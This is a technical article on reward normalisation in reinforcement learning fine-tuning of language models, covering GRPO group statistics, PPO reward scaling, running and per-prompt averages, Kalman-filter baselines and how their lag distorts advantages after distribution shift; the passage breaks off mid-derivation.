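# Reward normalisation in reinforcement learning fine-tuning and how it fails under distribution shift

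## What reward normalisation does in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Reward normalisation puts raw scores on a common scale before a reinforcement learning algorithm uses them to update a model, usually by subtracting an average from each score and dividing the result by a measure of the scores' spread. Developers apply it when they fine-tune large language models. The model produces several answers, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scored answers more likely. The average and the spread usually come from the training run's own recent data, so they change during the run. As a result, the same raw score can make an answer much more likely early in training but less likely later.

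### From a score to an update

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form of the training loop. Developers sample the model's responses to a prompt, each response gets a single number as its reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with higher reward more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because mathematically it is a probability distribution over possible responses. When the model acts as an agent, such as when it shops on a website or operates a computer, one response covers a whole episode of actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards during that episode.

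Rewards come from two main sources, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model's score can be any real number. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. These verifiable rewards are often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

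The policy gradient turns rewards into a change of parameters. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ it has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $y$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more likely. The advantage $A$ multiplies it. A positive advantage raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage sets how hard the push is.

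The simplest advantage is the raw reward, which works in expectation but is very noisy with a small sample. If all rewards lie between 7 and 9, every sampled response is pushed up strongly, and the poor ones become less likely only because the good ones are pushed up more. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, removes much of this noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that any baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so pushing every response with equal force cancels out on average. No such result covers dividing by a spread that differs from prompt to prompt.

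Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two algorithms that recur throughout the subject. It reuses each batch of responses for a few gradient steps, and it stops pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once that probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, sets that limit at 20%. The limit does not restrict the size of the advantage. PPO usually takes its baseline from a value network, an additional network that predicts the return from each point in the response. RLHF also normally adds a KL penalty for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model.

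*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the need for a value network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the paper's experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, every token in a response receives this normalised reward as its advantage.

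### The general form

GRPO's rule is one instance of a formula that covers nearly all normalisers:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - m}{s + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $r$ is the quantity to normalise, $m$ is an average, $s$ is a measure of spread, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update usually treats $m$ and $s$ as constants, so no gradient flows through them, as in *BV-Blend* (2026), a GRPO-like method.

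Suppose four responses to one mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3\times 0.25^2)/4} = 0.433$. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The four advantages sum to zero, so the lone success receives as much upward push as the three failures together receive downward. (Some implementations divide by three instead of four inside the square root. The spread is then 0.5 and the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5.)

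Now suppose one of the wrong responses were correct. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the first response's advantage drops from 1.73 to 1 although its own reward stayed the same. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes this dependence in its own trainer, where the deliberate changes to raw rewards are no larger than about 0.01 and the group statistics determine how much they affect the advantages. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

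### Three choices that define a normaliser

The formula leaves open what $r$ is, which data supply $m$ and $s$, and how long those data stay in the estimate.

Developers can normalise the reward, the return or the advantage. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF standardise the reward model's score before PPO uses it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) distinguishes three operations. The first divides rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum, so that the spread of returns sets the scale for individual rewards. The second normalises the reward and clips extreme values. The third normalises advantages within each minibatch, the data used for one gradient step.

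The set of rewards used to compute the statistics matters as much as which statistics are used. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares the two most common options: group statistics, computed over the responses to one prompt, and batch statistics, computed over all responses to all prompts in the step. If a batch contains the hard problem above, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, and an easy one with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, group statistics give a correct answer 1.73 on the hard problem and 0.58 on the easy one. Batch statistics give every correct answer 1, because the mean and standard deviation of the batch are both 0.5.

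Normalisation can also be done per task, a level between the group and the batch. *AgentRL* (2025) trains one model on five kinds of agent work, including household simulations, database queries and web shopping, which differ in difficulty and length. It normalises the advantages in each task to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that the model does not learn one task much faster than the rest. Without this step, the average success rate fell from 65.0% to 59.4%. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) normalises first within the group and then within the task category. *Segmenting Text* normalises by position in the response. It scores responses piece by piece, and opening pieces, which are often greetings, tend to score low across responses. A single global mean and standard deviation did not train a good model, so the paper let both vary with position.

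The last choice is how long to keep the statistics. GRPO computes $m$ and $s$ afresh at each step and then discards them. Running statistics keep a mean and standard deviation from one step to the next and update them with new data. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) did this for the targets of a value network, using an exponential moving average, in which the weight of old data shrinks by a fixed factor at each update. Frozen statistics are computed once and then stay fixed. Huang and colleagues scored the human-written reference summaries once, after training the reward model, and shifted its output so that those summaries averaged zero.

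A single method can combine these choices. Huang and colleagues' pipeline applies that frozen shift, optionally rescales the rewards in each minibatch without changing their mean, and then fully normalises the advantages. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts a fresh group mean but multiplies by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing by the spread.

Researchers do not agree on the best way to normalise rewards. Liu and colleagues observe that GRPO's designers recommend group statistics, proponents of the rival method REINFORCE++ prefer batch statistics, and proponents of a third method, Dr. GRPO, advise against dividing by the standard deviation. They suspect that differences in training data, starting models and experimental settings cause much of the disagreement.

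### Why practitioners normalise

The most immediate reason to normalise rewards is to control the size of the policy update. The advantage multiplies the gradient, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages therefore change the policy too much, while tiny ones make the update vanish.

Developers also normalise rewards so that one learning rate can serve many tasks. The problem is older than language models. Van Hasselt and colleagues worked on Atari games, where the rewards in Pong are −1 and +1 but eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 points. An earlier system clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which made the ghost worth no more than a point in Pong and taught the agent to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that supervised learning has a standard way to scale its targets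 in advance, and that reinforcement learning has none. Rewards do not exist until the policy has acted, and their size changes as the policy improves.

Reward model scores also have arbitrary units. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the general problem that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. Among Huang and colleagues' reward models, the average score on validation data was 2.1 for the smallest, 0.9 for the middle one and 4.8 for the largest. The middle model's average also varied between four random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4, more than twice the average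 itself. A score of 3 from such a model can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the model's other scores.

The benefit of normalisation in an ordinary run is less certain. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, compared minibatch normalisation, group normalisation and no normalisation, and found no significant difference in benchmark results or in the growth of response length. *Secrets of RLHF* likewise reports that PPO runs were similar with and without reward scaling. This may be partly because common optimisers such as Adam already divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying rewards by a constant factor. If so, scaling would matter most when the factor varies, because rewards differ between tasks, as in *AgentRL*, or change during the run.

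### When the order of outcomes survives

With $m$ and $s$ fixed, the normaliser is a positive affine transformation, meaning that it multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This preserves the ranking of outcomes. It also preserves the ranking of policies, because if $r' = \alpha r + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$, the expected reward of every policy changes from $J$ to $\alpha J + \beta$. *Learning to Compress Graphs via Dual Agents for Consistent Topological Robustness Evaluation* (2025) gives a short proof.

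The guarantee covers only outcomes that share the same $m$ and $s$. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses this condition to distinguish batch from group normalisation in language models. Batch normalisation applies the same constants to every sample in the batch, so it doesn't change which policy is best for that batch. Group normalisation applies factors that vary with the prompt, so the convergence proof no longer holds. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* gives an example with two groups, one with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the top response in both groups a value of 1.22, so a reward of 0.55 in one group counts as much as a reward of 1 in the other.

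Changes in the reward statistics over time have the same effect. Suppose a response earns 0.6 when the mean is 0.4 and the spread is 0.1, so its normalised value is +2. Later the mean has risen to 0.9 with the same spread, and a response that earns 0.8 gets −1. Normalisation has misranked the two responses, and the update discourages the better one.

With a baseline of 0.9, an answer that earns 0.8 gets a negative value, and the update makes it less likely. This is what a baseline should do if 0.9 is what the policy now typically earns on the same prompt, because 0.8 is then a poor result by current standards. But if the 0.9 comes from a stretch of easier prompts, an answer that earns 0.8 may be the best the policy can give to a hard one. The update then does harm, and the policy needs many further samples, in which worse answers get even more negative values, to correct it.

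### Three kinds of shift

The statistics go out of date whenever the distribution of rewards changes during training, and this can happen for three reasons.

*TMS* (2026) contrasts training on a fixed set of model answers with reinforcement learning, where the responses come from the evolving policy and their distribution changes with its ability. Any successful run therefore involves this kind of shift. If the policy in the worked example improves until three in four answers are right, the advantage of a correct answer falls from 1.73 to 0.58 and that of a wrong answer falls from −0.58 to −1.73.

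The prompts or tasks change too. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) lists what determines the prompts at each step: the training corpus, curriculum design, difficulty filters and schedulers that choose what to sample next. When a curriculum moves on to harder problems, the average reward drops even though the policy has not become worse.

The source of reward can change during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of older data, and then continues training the policy on the new scores. Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the retrained model may score the same response several points higher or lower. Test suites and graders can also change mid-run.

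These shifts often occur together, for instance when a difficulty filter drops problems because the policy has learned to solve them. A normaliser's response depends on which steps its statistics come from. If the reward model's scores all jump by the same amount, group statistics from the current step cancel the jump immediately, because the reward and the mean rise equally. With frozen statistics, the whole jump reaches the update. With running statistics, most of it reaches the update at first, then less at each step as the old data lose weight in the average.

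## Running means and standard deviations, and how far they lag behind a change

The rule that updates the statistics determines how quickly old data lose their weight. Most running normalisers use a cumulative average, an exponential moving average, or a variation on one of them. A cumulative average weights every reward since the start of training equally, while an exponential moving average gives more weight to recent ones.

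### Cumulative and moving averages

Welford's algorithm maintains a cumulative mean and variance without a stored list of past rewards. It keeps three numbers: the count $n$, the mean $M$, and the sum $S$ of squared deviations from the mean. When the reward $r_n$ arrives, the algorithm computes

$$M_n = M_{n-1} + \frac{r_n - M_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + (r_n - M_{n-1})(r_n - M_n),$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{S_n/n}$. For the rewards 2, 4 and 9, the mean goes from 2 to 3 to 5 and $S$ goes from 0 to 2 to 26, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26/3} = 2.94$, the same as a calculation from the full list. Each new reward moves the mean by $1/n$ of the distance between them, so the ten-thousandth reward has a thousandth of the influence that the tenth one had.

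Taha and Abdelhadi (2025), in *HEPPO-GAE*, use this update in a chip design that speeds up PPO. When they standardised the rewards of each training epoch separately, training diverged. They argue that this gave every epoch an average reward of zero, which erased the difference between early epochs with poor rewards and later ones with good rewards. They therefore carried the statistics over from epoch to epoch, and report that leaving the rewards in this standardised form raised cumulative reward by about 50%. The finding need not apply to GRPO, which computes fresh statistics at every step but has no value network that depends on a steady scale.

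The exponential moving average has a simpler update:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,x.$$

Here $x$ is the new reward or the average of a new batch, and $\beta$ is a number just below 1, such as 0.99. Data from $k$ updates ago have weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$, so the average $m$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ updates, which is 100 at $\beta = 0.99$ and 1,000 at 0.999. An implementation can estimate the variance by tracking the average of the squared rewards in the same way and subtracting $m^2$, as van Hasselt and colleagues do in PopArt.

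### PPO's reward scaling

The best-known running normaliser for rewards comes from OpenAI's PPO code. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, list it among nine details of that code which the original PPO paper barely described or left out. At each step of an episode, the code updates a rolling discounted sum,

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t,$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ of typically 0.99. It adds $R_t$ to the running statistics and divides the reward $r_t$ by the standard deviation of all the sums so far.

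The code does not subtract a mean, since doing so can erase the difference between long and short episodes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright. The average reward is also 1, so subtracting it would leave 0 on every step, and a long episode would have the same total reward as a short one.

The scaled rewards do not have a standard deviation of 1. If successive rewards are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the rolling discounted sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about $7.1\sigma$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Dividing the rewards by this gives them a standard deviation of about 0.14. In an example from the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments that includes this scaling, the variance of the rewards in one episode goes from 0.0009 to 0.0102, which is a similar standard deviation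 of 0.10. A comment in the source code says that using the discounted sum instead of the reward "makes no sense" and that the developers keep it for backward compatibility.

Engstrom and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations of four implementation details, including reward scaling, and tuned the learning rate for each combination. The highest rewards required reward scaling, a particular initialisation of the network's weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. *Secrets of RLHF* reports less benefit from reward scaling in PPO runs on language models.

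Gymnasium's documentation also warns that the wrapper does not scale rewards correctly when it has just been created or when the policy has changed recently. The policy changes at every update during training, so the warning always applies to some degree. Since version 1.0.0, developers have been able to freeze the statistics, which the documentation suggests doing for evaluation.

### How long the error lasts

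Suppose the average reward jumps by $D$, perhaps because a retrained reward model scores every response higher. Just before the jump, the moving average equals the old mean $\mu$. Each update multiplies the distance to the new mean, $\mu + D$, by $\beta$. After $n$ updates the average is therefore, apart from noise,

$$m_n = \mu + D(1-\beta^n),$$

and the remaining error is $\beta^n D$. It halves every $\ln 2/(-\ln\beta)$ updates.

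After $N$ updates before the jump and $n$ after it, a cumulative average has an error of $D\,N/(N+n)$. Halving the error takes another $N$ updates, which is 100 if the jump comes at step 100 and 10,000 if it comes at step 10,000.

| Running average | Updates until half the error is gone | Updates until 95% is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, $\beta = 0.9$ | 7 | 28 |
| Moving, $\beta = 0.99$ | 69 | 298 |
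| Moving, $\beta = 0.999$ | 693 | 2,994 |
| Moving, $\beta = 0.9999$ | 6,931 | 29,956 |
| Cumulative, after $N$ updates | $N$ | $19N$ |

These figures count updates of the statistics, which may happen once per reward, once per batch or once per visit to a prompt. With one update per training step, a moving average with a decay of 0.999 would still have 67% of the original error 400 steps after the jump.

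When the policy improves gradually, both averages lag behind the current mean. If the mean rises by $d$ per update, the moving average settles at $d\beta/(1-\beta)$ below it, or $99d$ at $\beta = 0.99$. The cumulative average, if it starts when the rise does, lags by half of the total rise. For example, if a policy's success rate climbs by 0.1 percentage points per update for 500 updates, from 20% to 70%, the moving average ends at about 60% and the cumulative average at about 45%.

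A shorter memory reduces the lag but makes the average noisier. For independent data with standard deviation $\sigma$, the moving average fluctuates with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is $0.23\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.9$, $0.07\sigma$ at 0.99 and $0.02\sigma$ at 0.999. A value of $\beta$ that suits a stable stretch of training therefore makes the average adapt too slowly after a jump, so no fixed value suits both.

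### How a jump in the mean inflates the spread

A jump in the mean also distorts the running standard deviation, even if the rewards are no more spread out than before. The running statistics then mix two sets of data with different means, and the distance between the means counts as spread. If the new data have a share $w$ of the total weight and the standard deviation within each set is $\sigma$, the pooled variance is

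$$\sigma^2 + w(1-w)D^2.$$

The second term is largest at $w = 1/2$, when old and new data have equal weight. With $\sigma = 1$ and $D = 4$, the pooled standard deviation peaks at $\sqrt{1+4} = 2.24$. A moving average at $\beta = 0.99$ reaches this peak 69 updates after the jump, and a cumulative average reaches it once the amount of data has doubled since the jump.

Immediately after the jump, a typical new reward is normalised to +4, because both statistics are still the old ones. When the standard deviation peaks at 2.24, the mean is still wrong by 2, so the same reward is normalised to 0.89. By then, the normalised difference between two responses whose raw rewards differ by 1 has shrunk from 1 to 0.45. After 298 updates it has recovered only to 0.75. The policy therefore gets a weaker signal about which responses are better, although the raw rewards still distinguish them just as well.

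PPO's reward scaling can magnify this effect. In long episodes, a rise of 0.5 in the reward per step raises the rolling sum by 0.5/(1−0.99) = 50, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the sum a standard deviation of only 7.1. The pooled standard deviation of the sum then peaks at 26, which is 3.7 times its proper value, and every scaled reward shrinks by that factor. If the code divided by the running standard deviation of the rewards instead, the same rise would increase the divisor by 3%. This calculation leaves out the build-up of the sum at the start of each episode, which also adds to the standard deviation and would weaken the effect.

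A normaliser avoids the inflation if it measures each batch's spread around that batch's own mean and then averages these spreads over time. Cross-Task Advantage Normalization, described below, does this.

### Separate statistics for each prompt

A change in the mix of prompts also shifts the overall mean, and some methods avoid this by keeping separate statistics for each prompt. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an image generator and normalised each reward with a running mean and standard deviation for its prompt. They drew 256 images per step and trained on up to 398 prompts. With the largest set, a prompt received less than one new image per step on average, so an image would often have had no others from the same prompt and step to be compared with.

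If each prompt has its own statistics, adding harder prompts doesn't change the average for the easy ones. But a prompt's statistics update only when that prompt comes up. If each prompt comes up once per pass through the data, a moving average with a decay of 0.99 takes 69 passes to halve an error, and the policy can change a great deal in that time.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, combine a cumulative record for each prompt with GRPO's current group. They normalise every reward twice: once with the mean and standard deviation of the current group, which gives $\hat A_{\text{new}}$, and once with those of all responses to the prompt so far, which gives $\hat A_{\text{total}}$. At the $i$-th step for that prompt they form two weighted averages,

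$$\tfrac{i-1}{i}\hat A_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{i}\hat A_{\text{total}} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{i}\hat A_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{i-1}{i}\hat A_{\text{total}},$$

and use whichever is closer to zero as the advantage.

One purpose is to learn from groups in which all rewards are equal. Suppose 8 of a prompt's 32 responses were correct over its first four steps, and all eight are correct in the fifth. GRPO gives each of these eight an advantage of zero. The cumulative record now has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so $\hat A_{\text{total}}$ is 1.22. The two averages are 0.24 and 0.98, and each correct response gets the smaller, 0.24.

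Yang and colleagues justify the cumulative record by assuming that the rewards for a prompt come from the same distribution throughout training. They base this assumption on research suggesting that this kind of training mainly raises the probability of correct answers the model can already produce. But if correct answers become more likely, the distribution of rewards changes.

The outdated record changes the advantages even for a prompt that the policy has largely learned. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct at the tenth step, but only 24 of the 80 sampled so far are. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The cumulative statistics give 1.53 and −0.65, because most earlier responses were wrong. After the weighting and the choice of the smaller value, each correct response gets 0.49 and the wrong one −0.85, about a third of its size under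 GRPO. The eight advantages sum to +2.6 instead of zero, so on balance the update pushes up the probability of the sampled responses.

In the experiments, an average of 71.8% of responses across four models had a nonzero advantage, compared with 43.8% under GRPO. The benefit for accuracy is harder to isolate. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 45.2% over several benchmarks with the full method, 41.6% with GRPO, and 42.4% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards and samples more. Yang and colleagues write that the new standardisation alone brought GRPO close to DAPO. That suggests it added less than one percentage point, and that most of the improvement came from two other changes, to the loss and to the clipping of updates.

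### A scale that persists from task to task

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply a running spread to rewards whose distribution changes abruptly and on schedule. They train a vision-language model on a sequence of tasks, without access to data from earlier tasks. In one experiment, they split the 200 classes of the ImageNet-R image collection into ten tasks of 20 classes each, with five labelled images per class. A response earns one point for the right class and one for the right format.

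They attribute the problem to the spread of rewards changing in the wrong direction at the boundary between tasks. Near the end of a task, most responses are correct, so the spread is small, and dividing by it inflates the advantages when there is little left to learn. At the start of the next task, rewards are lower and more varied, so dividing by the larger spread shrinks the advantages when the model should adapt quickly.

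The remedy, Cross-Task Advantage Normalization, keeps a moving average of the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch:

$$\hat\sigma \leftarrow \beta\hat\sigma + (1-\beta)\,\sigma_{\text{batch}}, \qquad A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{group}}}{\hat\sigma + \varepsilon}.$$

The mean still comes from the current group, so the ranking of responses to one prompt does not change. The program saves $\hat\sigma$ at the end of each task, and the next task starts from that value. The default $\beta$ is 0.999.

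Lou and colleagues tested this change separately from the paper's other proposal, a "retention reward" for responses that stay close to the policy from the previous task. They also trained a larger model to locate objects in the COCO image collection over five tasks. The accuracy column for COCO gives average precision, a standard detection score. Forgetting is the average drop, across earlier tasks, from the best result on each task to the final result.

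| Method | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R forgetting | COCO precision | COCO forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.67 | 20.02 | 14.64 | 6.67 |
| GRPO with the persistent scale | 79.43 | 13.17 | 16.27 | 4.73 |
| GRPO with the retention reward | 82.57 | 8.38 | 18.11 | 2.61 |
| Both | 85.92 | 4.69 | 19.31 | 1.39 |

The 4.8-point gain on ImageNet-R is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which is 1.3 points for GRPO and 1.7 with the persistent scale. The 1.6-point gain on COCO is smaller than GRPO's standard deviation between runs there, which is 2.2 points.

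It is less clear whether the memory across task boundaries produces the gain, because the method changes two things at once. GRPO divides by the spread of one group, eight responses to the same prompt. The new rule divides by a spread that covers all prompts in the batch, and it averages that spread over time. The first change alone makes a difference, because every prompt in a step then has the same divisor, and groups with nearly equal rewards no longer get inflated advantages. The ablation does not test dividing by the current batch's spread without memory, resetting $\hat\sigma$ at each boundary, or using a constant divisor, so it cannot separate the effect of pooling responses across prompts from the effect of the memory.

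Results for different values of $\beta$ give some indirect evidence that carrying the right amount of history into a new task is not crucial. With the retention reward also in use, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 84.58 at $\beta = 0.9$, 85.33 at 0.99, 85.92 at 0.999 and 85.63 at 0.9999. The half-life of the memory grows a thousandfold over this range, from 7 updates to 6,931, but accuracy varies by only 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation of any one result.

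The tasks are also so short that the default scale barely changes during each one. Each ImageNet-R task has 100 training images, which the model sees twice. With one image per update, a task lasts 200 updates, and at $\beta = 0.999$ the old value still makes up 82% of $\hat\sigma$ when the task ends. With eight images per update, the share is 98%. At $\beta = 0.9999$, the starting value makes up at least 82% of $\hat\sigma$ even after all ten tasks. That setting is close to dividing by a constant, and it did about as well as the best one.

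A nearly constant divisor would address the problem that Lou and colleagues describe. Late in a task, when most groups are uniformly correct, the differences between raw rewards are small, and a constant divisor keeps the advantages small too. The policy then changes little and is less likely to forget. If this explanation is right, the divisor helps because it doesn't adapt to the data. But the sweep over $\beta$ leaves room for doubt because it covers only the full method. Without the retention reward, the length of the memory might matter more.

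### Forgetting that depends on the policy

No fixed rate of forgetting suits both stable and changing stretches of training, so some methods vary the rate. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) sample one response per prompt instead of a group, and use a running estimate of the policy's success rate on that prompt as the baseline. How quickly the estimate forgets old results depends on how much the policy has changed.

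For rewards of 0 and 1, the tracker stores a discounted count of successes, $a$, and of failures, $b$. After a response with reward $r$, the update is

$$a \leftarrow \rho a + r, \qquad b \leftarrow \rho b + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The factor $\rho$ has the same role as $\beta$, but it depends on the policy. It equals $2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt, and $D_{\text{half}}$ is a constant that sets how sensitive $\rho$ is to $D$. In the experiments, $\rho$ stays between 0.875 and 0.96, which corresponds to a memory of 8 to 25 responses.

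Suppose two of eight initial responses to a prompt were correct, so $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $\hat v = 0.25$. If the next response is correct, its advantage under the old estimate is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, before the method normalises advantages over the batch. If the policy has barely moved and $\rho = 0.96$, the counts become 2.92 and 5.76, and the estimate rises to 0.336. If the policy has moved a lot and $\rho = 0.875$, the counts become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 0.344. The two estimates are almost the same after one update, but the difference in $\rho$ matters over many visits to the prompt. An old error halves in about 17 visits when $\rho = 0.96$ and in about 5 when $\rho = 0.875$.

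The KL divergence compares two policies and contains no information about rewards. If developers replace a test suite with a stricter one, the true success rate on a prompt might drop from 0.75 to 0.25. The policy is still the same, so $D$ is close to zero and the tracker forgets at its slowest rate, although its whole record is out of date. At first, correct responses get an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.75, and wrong ones get −0.75 instead of −0.25. Forgetting speeds up only once the policy has begun to change in response to the new tests. The tracker can also forget too quickly, because a policy can change its style considerably without becoming better or worse at a problem.

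The choice of prompts adds another delay. The method samples prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$ to concentrate on those with uncertain outcomes. A prompt with an estimate $\hat v$ near 1 comes up about an eleventh as often as one with an estimate of 0.5. If the policy can no longer solve a problem it had mastered, the estimate may stay wrong for a long time because few new responses arrive to correct it.

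With an 8-billion-parameter model on five sets of competition problems, Xu and Ding's method averaged 56.0% accuracy on single responses, against 55.7% for GRPO. The difference was larger for the majority answer among 32 responses, at 63.8% against 60.4%. Performance dropped sharply without the tracker. With a tracker but without the eight initial responses per prompt, performance dipped early and never fully recovered. A rival method with a fixed baseline, computed before training, also did worse. These comparisons support a baseline that follows the policy, but they do not include a tracker with a constant $\rho$, so they do not measure the benefit of the KL rule itself. *SuperFlow* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the tracker and the KL rule to train an image generator.

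### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter derives the rate of forgetting from a statistical model of the rewards. The model assumes that the true average drifts at random, with variance $Q$ per step, and that each observation differs from it by noise with variance $R$. The filter keeps an estimate $x$ of the average and a variance $P$ that expresses the uncertainty of this estimate. For each new return $G$ it computes

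$$P' = P + Q, \qquad K = \frac{P'}{P'+R}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + K(G-x), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P'.$$

The gain $K$ is the fraction of the way that the estimate moves toward the new return. It is large when the estimate is uncertain and small when the observations are noisy.

KRPO (2025) applies this idea to language models. According to *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025), KRPO replaces GRPO's group mean with filtered estimates of the mean and variance of the reward. *K-Score* proposes the filter as a general replacement for running statistics in policy gradient methods, and normalises each return as $(G - x)/\sqrt{P + \varepsilon}$.

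With fixed $Q$ and $R$, this divisor does not depend on the returns. $G$ appears only in the update of $x$, while $P$ depends on nothing except its own previous value, $Q$ and $R$. It converges to

$$P_\infty = \frac{\sqrt{Q^2+4QR}-Q}{2}$$

whatever rewards the agent receives. For $Q = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, $P_\infty$ is 0.095, so the method divides every return by 0.31 even if the returns become a hundred times larger. The reason is that $P$ measures how uncertain the average is, and a standard deviation measures how widely the returns vary.

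The gain also converges, to $K = P_\infty/R = 0.095$. From then on, the filter is identical to an exponential moving average with $\beta = 0.905$, and its errors halve every 7 returns. Because the method feeds in one return per time step, this average covers only part of a long episode, so the baseline reflects the agent's position within the episode at least as much as its progress in training.

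Xia and Li tested the method on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole, and LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft. PPO reached the target score on CartPole after 77 episodes with the filter and 306 with running means and standard deviations. On LunarLander it took 750 episodes with the filter and 991 with the running statistics. The table gives one figure for each case and no measure of variation between runs. A separate CartPole experiment kept $R$ at 1 and raised $Q$ from 0.0001 to 1 in factors of ten, and the agent needed 75, 71, 69, 170 and 98 episodes. By the formulas above, this increase in $Q$ shortens the memory and enlarges the divisor almost eightfold, from 0.10 to 0.79. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the fast learning is due to the adaptive average or the size of the signal.

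A second version estimates the noise from the data:

$$R \leftarrow 0.9R + 0.1(G-x)^2.$$

This makes the divisor respond partly to the returns. When $Q$ is much smaller than $R$, $P_\infty$ is about $\sqrt{QR}$, so a hundredfold increase in the spread of the returns raises the divisor only tenfold.

The second version's estimate also adapts more slowly just after a jump, when it should adapt faster. If the average return suddenly rises by 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the squared errors grow from about 1 to about 17. The formula attributes all of this growth to noise, so $R$ rises towards 17 and the gain, which is roughly $\sqrt{Q/R}$, falls towards a quarter of its former value. This version learned fastest in the CartPole plots, but the reward functions in CartPole and LunarLander never change during training, so neither task tests how it handles such a jump.

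## Subtracting an average, and when a good outcome gets a negative sign

A running mean can be wrong because it is out of date. A mean computed from the current step can also be wrong for a particular prompt if most of its rewards come from easier or harder prompts.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Let $b(x)$ be a baseline that may depend on the prompt $x$ but not on the sampled response $y$. Its contribution to the expected policy gradient is

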